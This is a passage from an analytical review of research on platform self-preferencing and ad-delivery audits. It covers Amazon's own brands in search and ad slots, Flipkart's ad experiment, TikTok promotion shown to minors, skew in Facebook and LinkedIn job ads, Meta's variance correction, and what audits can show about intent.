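The stockout study does not cover own-brand products. When Amazon runs out of AmazonBasics batteries, no other seller has them, so any shop would stop recommending them. The 8-point figure therefore applies only to products that both Amazon and other sellers offer, such as a Duracell pack.

Jürgensmeier and Skiera made a similar comparison in Europe and found almost no effect on search visibility. The two results can both be true, because a search ranking and a two-slot box are different systems and the studies cover different countries and years. Together, the studies are a reason not to treat "Amazon's algorithm" as a single system with a single bias.

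*What's in the Box?* uses a natural experiment to study how Amazon treats its own brand. Amazon sometimes shows a "Similar item to consider" box that suggests an alternative to the product on the page. The box often appears on Amazon Basics pages on the US site, but Amazon systematically suppresses it on those pages on the Canadian site. The researchers use the US site to identify rival products that would otherwise have been recommended in Canada, and estimate that these products sell 11% less there because of the suppression. The estimate depends on how well the US site predicts what the Canadian site would show without the suppression, since stock, prices and tastes differ between the two countries. The suppression is easier to establish than its effect on sales, because anyone can observe it by opening the same pages on both sites.

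### Amazon's search rankings before and after September 2023

The change in Amazon's search results in October 2023 is also a natural experiment, with less certainty about its cause. The 24-position advantage that Waldfogel found for Amazon's brands, in *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act*, was an average over the whole study. The regression behind it adjusted for price, star rating, number of ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship, and compared products only within the same search. To measure the change, Waldfogel split the period at 6 September 2023, when the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper:

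rank = product traits + α × Amazon brand + ψ × Amazon brand × after designation + search effect

A lower rank number is better. The estimate of α was −31.9, so Amazon's brands ranked about 32 positions better than similar products before the designation. The estimate of ψ was +10.6, so the advantage fell to about 21 positions afterwards.

Hidden appeal, meaning qualities that the traits don't capture, could explain the 32-position advantage of Amazon's brands before the change or the 21-position advantage after it, so the 11-position drop is more informative than either figure. If hidden appeal was worth 20 positions throughout, favouritism fell from 12 positions to 1. If it was worth nothing, favouritism fell from 32 to 21. The drop is 11 in both cases, provided that hidden appeal did not change. But if hidden appeal was worth 32 positions, the original ranking was fair and the change put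 Amazon's brands 11 positions too low. A before-and-after comparison therefore can't distinguish a platform that stops favouring its own products from one that starts ranking them too low.

### Comparing Amazon with other brands

Before the EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper, Amazon's ranking advantage was larger than that of any of the 142 other brands in Waldfogel's comparison, and afterwards it was still larger than about 98% of theirs. But Kleenex, Sony and Duracell also ranked much higher than their visible traits predicted, and *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* gives no reason to think Amazon favours them. Well-known brands can have a large advantage because people search for them by name. The comparison therefore shows that Amazon's advantage was unusual, but not that it was undeserved.

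The comparison over time is stronger evidence, because a general change to the algorithm should also have moved the eight other brands that Waldfogel tracked, and they stayed roughly where they were. Prices don't explain the fall either, because Amazon's brands were about 17% cheaper than other products in the same searches and that gap did not change detectably after the designation.

Most of the change came from which Amazon products appeared at all. Waldfogel points out that removing some of them at random would have left the average rank of the rest about the same. The average worsened because the products that disappeared had mostly ranked near the top.

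### What else could explain the fall

The EU designated Amazon a gatekeeper and the FTC sued it in the same month, so the timing can't show which of them caused the fall. Comparing EU sites with others might have, since the EU's rule applies only in the EU. Waldfogel estimated an extra change of 0.7 positions on EU sites, with a margin of error of about 2.6, so the fall was about the same elsewhere.

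That result could mean that the EU rule had no effect, or that Amazon uses one ranking system worldwide and changed it everywhere to comply. In the second case, non-EU sites would not be a useful comparison group, because the rule would have affected them too.

A business decision could also explain the fall in the rankings of Amazon's own brands. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2023 that Amazon had dropped dozens of them and had discussed leaving the private-label business altogether as a concession to the FTC. Waldfogel's counts left out the discontinued products, but a company that is winding down its brands, whether to cut costs or to please a regulator, might also stop promoting the ones it keeps. Their rankings would then fall even if Amazon had not decided to treat rivals more fairly.

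The time of year is a less plausible explanation, because Amazon's brands stayed at the lower level until the data ended in March 2024. However, the data cover only one autumn, so they can't show whether the brands usually slip before the holidays.

In slides for a February 2025 talk, Waldfogel left the cause open: "Perhaps response to DMA and other pressures, perhaps something else". There is strong evidence that Amazon changed how it treated its own brands, but no single explanation for the change has strong support. Waldfogel also notes that the change could have left shoppers worse off if Amazon's products had deserved their earlier positions.

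### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

Farronato and colleagues tested what shoppers do when Amazon's brands are hidden. Their Webmunk browser extension assigned participants at random to one of three groups. It changed nothing for the first, hid Amazon's brands from the second, and hid an equal number of randomly chosen products from the third. The remaining results moved up to fill the gaps.

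Each participant picked six product types from a list of 23, such as batteries, socks and paper towels, and saved one product of each type to an Amazon wish list. To make the choices matter, the researchers randomly selected one in three of those who finished, bought each of them a random item from their list and gave them the rest of a $50 budget as a gift card. The main data consist of 9,463 choices by 1,579 people in 2023.

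The third group controls for the other effects of hiding Amazon's brands. Hiding them shortens the list, and the extension also removed the comparison tables and "Frequently Bought Together" boxes from product pages for both groups with hidden products. Since both groups had these changes, a difference between the second group and the third comes from the absence of Amazon's brands.

The table covers the five product groups in which Amazon had its own brands:

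| Average for the chosen products | Nothing hidden | Amazon's brands hidden | Random products hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon brand | 9% | 2% | 10% |
| Major brand other than Amazon's | 43% | 47% | 42% |
| Price | $21.16 | $20.58 | $20.67 |
| Star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Number of customer ratings | 27,718 | 19,085 | 26,024 |
| Sponsored | 28% | 28% | 29% |

The 2% arose because participants could still reach Amazon's brands through past orders and a few other pages.

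People who could not see Amazon's brands chose products with similar prices and star ratings but far fewer customer ratings. They did not search more, open more product pages or turn to ads more often. Over the next eight weeks, Amazon's share of their visits to shopping sites stayed at about 54%. As expected, hiding Amazon's brands made no difference in toothpaste, deodorant and other personal care products, where Amazon had no brands at the time.

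These averages include every choice, but hiding Amazon brands probably changed only about 8 in 100. The effect on those choices is about 12 times the difference between the second and third groups. By that estimate, people who gave up an Amazon brand chose a product that had roughly 84,000 fewer ratings and cost about $1 less. The margin of error for the price is about $9 either way, which is too wide to conclude that the substitutes cost the same. The estimate for star ratings is more precise, with a margin of about 0.14 stars.

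The fall in the number of customer ratings may mean that people settled for less proven products, or only that earlier placement had helped Amazon's brands collect ratings. Farronato and colleagues found that Amazon's brands gained ratings faster than similar products at every stage after launch, which is consistent with both explanations.

### Measuring the effect of position

Hiding products at random also helps with the adjustment that outcome tests need, because it moved the remaining products up the page for reasons unrelated to their quality. If the extension hid three products above a pack of socks, the socks might move from fifth place to second. The researchers recorded both the position Amazon had assigned and the position the participant saw, and estimated a separate effect for each. The position on the screen affects how easily people find a product, while the assigned position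 reflects the information Amazon's algorithm had about it.

About half of the link between rank and choice came from position itself, and about half came from qualities that the data did not capture. Aguiar and colleagues found a similar split for Spotify's playlists. Based on a statistical model of shoppers' choices, moving a product from fifth place to first, with nothing else changed, would roughly double the odds that a shopper chose it over any other product on the page. The margin of error is more than half the size of the effect.

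### The modelled loss to shoppers

Farronato and colleagues used a model to estimate how much shoppers would lose without Amazon's brands, because the experiment alone can't show this. Its 1,579 participants did not report how much they valued each choice, and prices on the site did not respond to what they saw. The model estimates how much each shopper values a product from its price, rating, delivery, position and brand, and some of these preferences vary between people. It also assumes that sellers set the prices that maximise their profits. The researchers then removed Amazon's brands from the model, moved the other products up and let sellers change their prices.

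| Simulated change | Consumer surplus per search | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $3.23 | – |
| Remove Amazon's brands | $3.06 | −5.4% |
| Remove Amazon's brands, with rivals' prices fixed | $3.08 | −4.8% |
| Remove the same number of random products | $3.14 | −3.0% |
| Move Amazon's brands down six positions | about $3.22 | −0.3% |

Some of the 5.4% loss arises because removing any products reduces choice. The loss from removing Amazon's brands was nearly twice the loss from removing random products, and the difference measures how much more those brands are worth to shoppers than typical products. Rivals' prices rose by only 0.2%, so price competition contributed little. The loss appeared in all 19 product types where Amazon had brands, and was among the largest for batteries.

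The size of these losses depends on assumptions that the experiment did not test. Prices did not vary randomly, so the researchers set shoppers' average price sensitivity to match a survey of Amazon sellers' profit margins. If shoppers cared less about price than this, the loss in dollars would be larger. Participants had to choose something on Amazon, so the researchers used visits to other shopping sites to estimate how often people would buy elsewhere or not at all. That put Amazon's share at about 53%. If the true share were 90%, the 5.4% loss would fall to roughly 3%. The model also leaves out new products that might enter the market if Amazon's brands disappeared.

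### Moving Amazon's brands down the page

The last row of the table is the most relevant to audits. In the organic results, Amazon's brands ranked about six positions higher than products with the same visible traits. The advantage was still about five positions after the researchers used their model to adjust for hidden appeal as well. Moving the brands down by six positions reduced consumer surplus by 0.3%, or about a cent per search, and moving them down by five reduced it by 0.26%. A regulator who concluded from the advantage that Amazon's ranking was biased might therefore wrongly expect a correction to help shoppers.

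On average, people in the study valued Amazon's brands less than major brands and about as much as other products, but parents and people who had bought Amazon's brands before valued them more. Demoting Amazon's brands makes those shoppers look further down the page for the product they want, and other shoppers gain too little to make up for it.

The researchers still found an advantage for Amazon's brands that shoppers' average tastes could not explain, so the finding does not mean that the ranking was even-handed. It also does not measure what rivals lose when they rank lower. The estimated loss to shoppers is so small that "no gain" describes it better than "harm". The result comes entirely from the simulation, since no participant saw a page with Amazon's brands moved down. In Reimers and Waldfogel's model of the Kindle deals page, by contrast, bias cost shoppers 3.3% of their surplus,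 so the effect of correcting a ranking may depend on the products and on how biased the ranking was.

Fradkin, one of the three researchers, joined Amazon on 11 August 2025, six days after they submitted a first draft, according to the August version by Farronato and colleagues. According to the September version, the other two did not discuss later changes with Fradkin. Those changes included lowering the estimated loss from 5.5% to 5.4%. The plan for the randomised comparisons was public before the analysis, which limits how far anyone could have adjusted them to suit a conclusion, but the simulations involve more judgement.

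### Replacing organic results with ads on Flipkart

Platforms can run experiments that outsiders can't, because they control the page. Abhishek, Jerath and Sharma (2025) analysed a large experiment at Flipkart, the Indian marketplace, in which some searches showed ads in prominent positions where others showed organic results. This allowed them to compare an ad with the organic listing it displaced from the same slot. Scraped pages don't allow this comparison, because they don't show the displaced listing in that slot.

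*The Impact of "Retail Media" on Online Marketplaces* found that the effect of ads depended on the product category. In electronics, ads got fewer clicks and purchases than the organic listings they replaced, and the organic listings around them did better than they would have without the ads. In clothing and footwear, the ads did better than the listings they replaced, and the organic listings around them did worse.

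Ads got fewer clicks than the organic results they replaced, but nearby organic results gained enough clicks to make up the difference. For example, an ad might get 7 clicks per 100 searches in a slot where an organic phone charger would get 10, while the organic results nearby gain 3 between them. When Flipkart raised the sponsored share of results by about 10 percentage points, total clicks and purchases did not change in any category. This held even when as many as a quarter of listings were sponsored, according to Columbia Business School, where Jerath works.

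The researchers explain the difference between categories by whether Flipkart or the seller knows more about a product. Flipkart may already know which headphones suit a search for "headphones", so the seller of a less relevant pair gains the most from buying a better position. In clothing, the seller may know better than Flipkart that a new shirt matches what people want, and can pay for a slot to show it to them. The researchers work this out in the paper's *Online Appendix* for a marketplace with one highly relevant seller and two less relevant ones.

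Yu found a similar pattern on Amazon using a model instead of an experiment. Removing ads in the simulation left shoppers worse off on average but better off in nearly 40% of markets. Ads tended to be more useful where the organic ranking was a poor guide to what shoppers wanted, as in markets with newer or more varied products. Yu also estimated that shoppers and sellers would both be better off if Amazon had fewer ad slots than it did in 2022, but not if it had none.

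### Reading price and relevance gaps

Dash and colleagues found that many of the top ads on Amazon were for products far down the organic ranking. The Flipkart experiment suggests that such a gap can mean opposite things in different categories. A headphone ad from page four of the organic results may be a poor match that the shop had ranked correctly, while a shoe ad from the same page may be a good match that the shop had not yet recognised. Averaging across categories would hide this difference, so it's better to report relevance gaps by category, along with how new the advertised products are.

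A low organic rank is more worrying for products with long sales records and few differences in style. Batteries probably belong in that group, although the experiment did not report on them separately.

The experiment provides less evidence about prices, because its main results concern clicks and purchases. If shoppers buy an advertised pair of shoes as often as the cheaper pair it displaced, they may think the shoes are better, or some may pay more simply because the ad came first. The Webmunk experiment showed that position affects sales, and both pairs had a prominent slot. To separate these explanations, a platform could show the same ad at different prices, or track returns and repeat purchases.

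The stable totals show that more ads did not drive shoppers away in the short run, which matters to Flipkart because it also earns money from the ads. They don't show that shoppers found equally good products, or that sellers whose organic listings lost their slots did as well as before. The experiment also didn't compare Flipkart's own brands with others, so it provides no evidence on whether Flipkart favours its own brands when assigning slots.

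## Test accounts and purchased ads on social media

Outside researchers can't rearrange Flipkart's pages, but on social media they can create the accounts that receive recommendations or buy the ads that a platform delivers. They have mostly used these methods to study how platforms treat groups of people, such as minors or women, rather than groups of products.

A personalised feed has no shared page to crawl. Two people who open TikTok at the same moment get different videos, and what each person watches affects what they see next. A researcher therefore creates two accounts that differ in one trait, such as age, makes both behave the same way, and records everything they receive. The researcher can then compare the two accounts, as well as the organic and sponsored items in each feed.

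### The TikTok audit of ads shown to minors

The EU's Digital Services Act bans platforms from showing minors ads based on profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests. The Act counts a video as an ad only if the platform itself is paid to promote it. The ban therefore applies when a cosmetics brand pays TikTok to show a video, but not when the brand pays an influencer to post the same video. The influencer's video is an organic result with a commercial purpose.

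Solarova, Jakubcik and colleagues (2026), in *The DSA's Blind Spot*, studied both kinds of video on TikTok in December 2025. They created pairs of accounts that appeared to be in Germany, one registered as 16 or 17 years old and the other as 20 or 21. The accounts in each pair had the same gender and interest, which was beauty, fitness, gaming or politics. The small age gap makes generational tastes an unlikely explanation for any difference. TikTok's only direct information about age was the date of birth given at registration.

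On the first day, each account searched for terms such as "makeup" or "skincare", and a language model judged which results fitted the account's interest. The account watched those videos to the end, liked them and bookmarked them. For the next ten days, the two accounts in each pair scrolled TikTok's main feed at the same time for an hour a day, engaging with matching videos and skipping the rest. The researchers recorded every video, even those skipped. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) found in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* that the model identified topics correctly in 95% to 98% of cases, but they tested it on subjects such as vaccination and US politics.

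A second model examined three frames from each video and sorted the videos into four groups:

- Formal ads, which TikTok had labelled "Sponsored" or "Ad" because it received payment.
- Disclosed promotion, where the creator or brand had used TikTok's setting to add the label "Paid partnership" or "Promotional content".
- Undisclosed promotion, which had no such label but showed signs of a commercial purpose, such as a discount code.
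- All other videos.

Two of the researchers checked 113 videos by hand and agreed with the model's choice of group in 90% and 88% of cases. They dropped the politics pair because its feeds had narrowed to material that the model handled poorly, such as AI-generated satire. That left six accounts:

| | Three minor accounts | Three adult accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Videos shown | 2,395 | 4,700 |
| Formal ads | 28 | 515 |
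| Disclosed promotion | 14 | 38 |
| Undisclosed promotion | 223 | 528 |
| Promotion of any kind, share of videos | 11% | 23% |

The adult fitness account received 301 formal ads, while the minor's fitness account received none. Undisclosed promotion made up 84% of the commercial videos shown to minors and 49% of those shown to adults. (*What do children see on TikTok?*, a summary by the researchers' institute, KInIT, puts the adult figure at about 51%.) As a share of all videos, undisclosed promotion was slightly lower for minors (9%) than for adults (11%). It made up a much larger share of minors' commercial videos because they received few formal ads.

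### How closely the promotion matched each account's interest

The researchers then counted how many commercial videos matched the account's interest. Some would match by chance, so they used the other accounts of the same age as a baseline. In the next table, "creator promotion" combines the disclosed and undisclosed groups. The last column shows how common the topic was in the creator promotion that those other accounts received.

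| Account | Formal ads that matched | Creator promotion that matched | Baseline for creator promotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, minor | 1 of 21 | 136 of 148 (92%) | 6% |
| Beauty, adult | 2 of 6 | 154 of 240 (64%) | 4% |
| Fitness, minor | none shown | 40 of 45 (89%) | 5% |
| Fitness, adult | 58 of 301 (19%) | 214 of 233 (92%) | 25% |
| Gaming, minor | 3 of 7 | 41 of 44 (93%) | 0% |
| Gaming, adult | 49 of 208 (24%) | 82 of 93 (88%) | 1% |

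Among minors, the match rate for creator promotion was 84 to 93 percentage points above the baseline. Solarova and colleagues compare this with the rate for formal ads shown to adults, which was 10 to 16 points above the adults' baseline, and conclude that profiling was five to eight times stronger for the minors. But the two groups differ in both the viewer's age and the kind of promotion. Among adults, creator promotion was 60 to 87 points above the baseline, so most of the difference comes from the kind of promotion. *The DSA's Blind Spot*, KInIT's blog post about the paper, describes the minors' rate as five to eight times what the law permits for adults, but the Digital Services Act sets no maximum match rate for adults.

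The researchers also conclude that TikTok's formal ads comply with the ban. The small number of formal ads is better evidence for this than their topics are. Only 4 of the 28 formal ads shown to minors (14%) matched their interests, with a margin of error of about 13 points, so the true rate could equal the 21% for adults.

Unlike a paired audit of a shop, this audit has no reference list for comparison. The accounts engaged only with videos on one topic, so TikTok probably filled their feeds with that topic, whether or not the videos were commercial. If 92% of the ordinary videos in the minor beauty account's feed were also about beauty, its creator promotion would be no more personalised than the rest. The paper doesn't report the match rate for ordinary videos, although the first model had judged the topic of every video as it appeared. The audit therefore shows that minors receive commercial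 videos chosen to fit their interests, but not that TikTok targets those videos more precisely than others.

The number of undisclosed promotions is also uncertain. The second model was instructed to look for product names, prices and endorsements as well as discount codes, so it could count a teenager praising a mascara she bought herself as undisclosed promotion. Like the model, the human checkers couldn't see payments. About four in five videos in the feeds, 5,749 in all, weren't commercial. If the model mistook 5% of them for promotion, it would have produced nearly 290 false cases, compared with the 751 undisclosed promotions it found.

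The audit used only one account for each combination of age and interest, so it can't separate the effect of age from chance differences between two feeds. Pecher and colleagues ran 68 accounts, four for most combinations of traits, so they could observe such differences. Solarova and colleagues also acknowledge that real teenagers have several interests and that TikTok may treat new accounts differently from established ones. Neither the paper nor KInIT's posts include a response from TikTok to the findings. TikTok states on a page last updated in April 2025 that it limits advertisers' ability to target people under 18 in the European Economic Area and several other places.

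### Relying on the platform's labels

Creators and brands labelled only 14 (6%) of their 237 promotions shown to minors and 7% of those shown to adults. An auditor who counted only labelled videos would have found 42 of the 265 commercial videos shown to minors. One who counted only formal ads would have found that 14% of them matched the minors' interests, whereas 83% of all commercial videos did.

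Missing labels also let promotional videos into the organic list. If an auditor used all unlabelled videos as a neutral organic reference, promotion would make up 9% of the minors' reference list and 23% of the beauty account's. Comparing formal ads with such a list would partly mean comparing two kinds of advertising.

TikTok requires creators to disclose paid posts, but it largely relies on them to comply. Before the main audit, Solarova and colleagues reviewed about 50 videos by 15 influencers. Some influencers had used only a hashtag or a discount code, and others had chosen the wrong label, apparently without any correction by TikTok. TikTok's public library of commercial content also relies on creators, because a promotional post that TikTok wasn't paid to show appears there only if its creator disclosed it.

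The library's records of formal ads have also been unreliable. *European Commission preliminarily findings* (Lacourt, 2025) reports that the Commission concluded in May 2025 that TikTok's ad repository appeared to breach the Act. TikTok has since made commitments to address those concerns (Lexology PRO, *TikTok to challenge categorically false DSA addictive design findings*). But even a complete repository of formal ads would leave out most of the promotion that minors in the audit saw.

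### Buying ads to see who receives them

With a test account, a researcher records everything that one invented person receives. In a purchased-ad audit, the researcher places an ad and uses the platform's reports to find out which groups of real people saw it. The researcher chooses the audience, budget, timing and bidding strategy, then runs two versions of the ad at once that differ in one thing, such as the picture.

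Like Amazon, Facebook ranks competing ads by bid and predicted response. It multiplies the two and adds a score for the ad's quality. Suppose an advertiser bids $4 per click on a job ad, and Facebook predicts that 2% of men and 1% of women will click. Leaving quality aside, the ad is worth 8 cents for a man and 4 cents for a woman. If the best rival ad is worth 6 cents for everyone, the job ad reaches only men. Competition can have the same effect even when the predictions are equal. If 1.5% of both groups would click, the ad is worth 6 cents for everyone, but it still reaches only men if rival ads are worth 5 cents for men and 7 cents for women.

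Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated these two causes on Facebook, spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads. To measure the effect of competition, they ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The ads with the lowest budgets reached audiences that were over 55% men, and those with the highest budgets reached audiences that were under 45% men. This is consistent with women costing more to reach.

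The researchers then kept the audience and budget the same and changed the content. Ads about bodybuilding reached audiences that were over 80% men, and ads about cosmetics reached audiences that were over 90% women. Changing only the picture also changed who saw the ad. To test whether this effect came from users' clicks or from Facebook's automated analysis of the picture, they made the pictures more than 98% transparent. People saw a blank white square, but Facebook's software could still read the image data. The ads still reached significantly different audiences, so the software's predictions must have caused at least part of the skew.

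Facebook doesn't report the race of the people who see an ad, so "Discrimination through Optimization" (Ali et al., 2019) inferred it from their region. The researchers used North Carolina voter records, which include race, to build an audience of white voters from some regions and Black voters from others. They built a second audience with the regions swapped to separate the effects of race and region. All the job ads targeted the same audience, but in the most extreme cases, the people who saw ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white, those who saw ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw ads for taxi jobs were 75% Black.

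### Paired job ads

A platform could reply that it shows lumber jobs to men because more men are qualified for them. US employment law allows some preferences based on genuine job requirements. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021), in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, tested this explanation by advertising pairs of jobs that need similar qualifications but have different shares of women among their workers:

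| Job | Employer with fewer women | Employer with more women |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery driver | Domino's (2% of drivers) | Instacart (over 50%) |
| Software engineer | Nvidia (about 14% of technical staff) | Netflix (35%) |
| Sales associate | Leith Automotive (18% in car dealerships) | Reeds Jewelers (62% in jewellery shops) |

The researchers ran both ads in each pair at the same time, to the same audience, for up to $50 each. They did this with three audiences for each pair, on both Facebook and LinkedIn. In all nine Facebook runs, the share of women who saw the ads differed significantly between the two, in the same direction as the gap between the workforces. The gaps were smaller when the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many people as possible instead of those most likely to apply, but there was still a gap in at least two of the three runs for each job.

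On LinkedIn, only one of the nine runs showed a significant gap, which was barely past the threshold and could easily be a false positive. But the test wasn't sensitive enough to rule out a modest skew. In one run of the driver ads, women made up 49% of the known viewers for Domino's and 54% for Instacart, a gap of about 5 points with a margin of error of 6.5. The researchers had to infer gender from viewers' counties, and LinkedIn had hidden the county for more than 40% of the views of those ads.

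Pairing jobs in this way controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may be more likely than men to click on an Instacart ad, and an algorithm that predicts clicks would then show it to more women. Imana and colleagues argue that using such predictions may be unlawful even when they are accurate, because the law's exception covers job requirements, not engagement. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether the law applies to ad platforms and how to divide responsibility between a platform and an advertiser who asks for clicks.

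### Meta's correction for skewed ads

A 2019 settlement ended targeting by age and gender for housing, employment and credit ads on Facebook, but Ali and colleagues had shown that skew can arise without such targeting. A 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice required Meta, Facebook's owner, to correct the delivery of housing ads. Meta's Variance Reduction System compares each group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among the people the ad could reach. If women receive 60% of an ad's views and 50% of all ad views in that audience, the variance is 10%. The system then raises or lowers the ad's bids for different users to shrink the gap. For housing ads with at least 1,000 views, the variance must be at most 10% for gender in about 92% of ads, and for race in 81%.

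Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system with 36 pairs of identical ads for products and services such as hair care, golf and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair as a housing ad, which turned the correction on. Each ad ran for one day on a $20 budget. In all 18 pairs that tested variance by race, it was above 10% without the correction and below 10% with it.

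That result is partly circular. Outsiders can't see the audience shares that Meta uses as its target, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the results of the corrected ads, and those ads will naturally be close to their own average. The hair product ad is stronger evidence because the change in its audience doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users made up 60% to 65% of its audience without the correction and about 43% with it. When the researchers declared the same ad as an employment or credit ad, the figure was 55% to 60%. Meta had voluntarily extended the system to those categories, but the system appears to correct ads in them much less.

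The corrected ads also reached about 10% fewer people on average and cost about 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests of the hair product ad, fewer people in both groups saw it. The settlement allows this because it counts views rather than people. An ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender. The official reviewer, which Meta pays, recalculates the results from data that Meta provides, but it runs no ads of its own and receives no cost data.

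### What purchased ads control for and what they leave out

In the battery audit, three unknowns could explain much of Amazon's advantage in the sponsored lists. Purchased ads deal with each of them:

| Unknown in scraped lists | Purchased ads |
|---|---|
| Which sellers advertised | The researcher places every ad in the comparison |
| How much each seller bid | Both ads have the same budget and bidding settings |
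| Which shoppers each seller targeted | Both ads have the same audience, or random samples of the same group |

Running the ads at the same time also exposes them to similar competition. The competition is most similar when both ads target the same people, as in the job ads. Two identical ads would compete with each other for those people, so the 2025 test of Meta's system used separate random audiences. Rival advertisers may have bid differently for each audience, which is one reason the researchers repeated every test three times. Facebook normally places the individual bids itself, so the researcher controls the settings but not the amount of each bid.

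Small budgets are a more serious limitation. Ali and colleagues found that the budget alone can change an ad's audience, so the result of a $20 test may not hold for a company that spends $20,000. Larger tests are expensive. The 2021 job ads covered only three occupations and cost almost $5,000 in total. Researchers also depend on the platform's own reports of who saw the ads, which may be incomplete, as LinkedIn's were.

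Researchers can't learn how a platform delivers ordinary posts from purchased ads alone. If ordinary posts about lumber work also reach mostly men, the ad system may be repeating a pattern found throughout the feed. A researcher could check this by publishing the same content as an ordinary post and as an ad, but the post would go partly to the account's followers, so the two would start with different audiences.

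The method can't directly test whether a marketplace favours its own brands either, because an outsider can't place an ad as Amazon Basics. But a researcher who became a seller could test part of the question by advertising two nearly identical backpacks with the same bids, having Amazon deliver one and shipping the other independently. If the backpack Amazon delivered won far more ad slots, the seller's advertising budget couldn't explain the difference, though it could for the backpacks Amazon delivered in the Indian audit.

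## What audits can and cannot establish about intent

If the backpack that Amazon delivered won most of the ad slots in such a test, the researcher would know that Amazon's delivery service helps a product win ad slots, but not whether anyone at Amazon intended this. People who accuse a platform of favouring its own products usually make five claims at once, and audits support some of them much better than others.

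| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | Public evidence about Amazon's own brands |
|---|---|---|
| They appear more often in ads than in organic results | Paired lists from repeated crawls | 16% of sponsored slots on Indian battery pages, 1.3% of organic ones |
| Amazon's ownership causes the gap | Adjusted comparisons, natural and randomised experiments | An advantage of 1.2-fold to sixfold for the same batteries, depending on the adjustment |
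| A particular mechanism produces it | Auction records, code with its live settings | Amazon's answers to Congress |
| The company knows about it | Internal reports, complaints from sellers, letters from auditors | News investigations and academic audits since 2020 |
| The company aims at it | Instructions to staff, targets, rules written for the purpose | Company documents, few of them about own brands |

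The claims get harder to establish from top to bottom, but a lower claim can be true even if those above it are false. An email telling engineers to boost AmazonBasics would be evidence of the aim even if the boost never worked and no gap appeared.

### From a gap to a purpose

The argument from a paired audit to an accusation usually runs like this:

1. Own brands do better in sponsored slots than in organic ones.
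2. The organic list is a fair yardstick.
3. Nothing except ownership explains the gap.
4. Therefore the platform meant to favour its brands.

The Indian audits support the first premise for the dates they covered, though the size of the gap today is uncertain.

The organic results may not be a fair baseline, and if they aren't, an audit can find favouritism where there is none. Suppose Amazon's own-brand batteries deserve 4% of the slots in both lists, but Amazon limits them to 2% of the organic list to avoid criticism. An auction that treated every bidder alike would then give them 4% of the ads, and the auditor would report a twofold disparity. Jürgensmeier and Skiera's European results suggest this could happen in practice, since Amazon Basics products had about half the organic visibility that their traits predicted.

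Scraped data can't rule out other explanations for the gap, because it doesn't include bids. High bids alone could account for the remaining battery advantage if few rivals matched them. Experiments can rule out such causes, but the stockout study, for example, covers only Amazon's sales of other companies' products.

Even if ownership causes the gap, Amazon may not have intended it. Ownership can affect placement through a delivery score or a profit forecast that nobody designed with brands in mind. Dash and colleagues warned in 2024 that features of platforms make it hard to deduce anti-competitive intent from observed behaviour, and said they were not trying to decide whether Amazon had broken the law.

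A gap is weak evidence of deliberate favouritism if it would probably appear anyway. Suppose an auditor initially puts the probability of deliberate favouritism at 50%. The auditor estimates that a gap this large would appear in 90% of shops that deliberately favour their own brands and in 60% of other shops, because shops tend to advertise their own goods heavily. Finding the gap then raises the probability of deliberate favouritism only to 60%.

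Suppose that investigators with access to company files would find a memo ordering the practice in 30% of the shops that do it deliberately and in 1% of the others. Finding a memo would raise the probability that a shop acted deliberately from 50% to 97%. Finding none would lower it only to 41%, because many deliberate practices leave no memo. These numbers are invented, but they show why one document can be stronger evidence of intent than half a million scraped recommendations.

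### Amazon's answers to Congress

After a hearing in July 2019, David Cicilline, the chairman of the House antitrust subcommittee, complained of "evasive, incomplete, or misleading answers" from Google, Facebook and Amazon, according to the subcommittee's *Cicilline Criticizes Tech Firms for Evasive Testimony, Requests Answers to Questions*. That October, Amazon answered the subcommittee's written questions in *Responses to Questions for the Record* (2019), the source of the figures on own-brand products and ad space that later audits relied on.

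Amazon wrote in reply to four questions that it reserves no advertising space for its own brands. It added that its display and video programmes promote those brands on Amazon only when no other company's ad is available, and that it does not restrict other sellers' access to ad space in categories where it has a brand.

Dash and colleagues read the replies as clear evidence that Amazon can reserve ad space for itself. That reading goes further than what Amazon wrote, but the difference may matter little to a rival. Amazon also wrote that it decides whether to fill a space with other companies' ads or with "merchandising placements" for its own brands, so it can take any space it wants without reserving it.

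When the subcommittee asked who pays for own-brand sponsored ads, Amazon answered only about merchandising placements. The own-brand batteries in the Indian audit appeared in a row labelled as sponsored, so that answer doesn't explain how they got there.

Amazon could promote its own brands heavily in some categories and still give them only 2% to 3% of sponsored space overall, the figure it reports. If those brands were absent from the ads in 80% of searches and held 12.5% of the ad space in the rest, their average share across all searches would be 2.5%.

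Amazon's answer on organic rankings was firmer. It wrote that its algorithms do not factor in whether a product is an own brand, whether its seller has bought ads or whether the seller uses Amazon's warehouses. This could be literally true even if all three affect the ranking indirectly. For example, ads increase purchases, and Amazon wrote in the preceding answer that it considers how often customers buy an item. The claim also covers only the ranking of "shopping results", a term that may leave out merchandising placements.

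Definitions also matter for Amazon's answer about ad space. Dash and colleagues cite a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon limited its largest rivals' ability to buy ads on searches for Amazon devices such as Fire TV and Echo Show. If Amazon doesn't count those devices as private brands, the report doesn't contradict that answer.

### Mechanisms that fit the same gap

At least four mechanisms could give own brands a large share of the ads, and only some involve a decision to favour those brands.

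Amazon might place its own products in ad slots without an auction. An outsider could look for signs of this by tracking the share of ad slots that go to Amazon's brands as rivals' bids rise, for instance before Christmas. In an ordinary auction, that share would fall if Amazon's brands kept their bids fixed. If Amazon allocated the slots separately, the share might not change. The test isn't conclusive, because a company that wants revenue would also give its own brands fewer free slots when rivals offered more for them.

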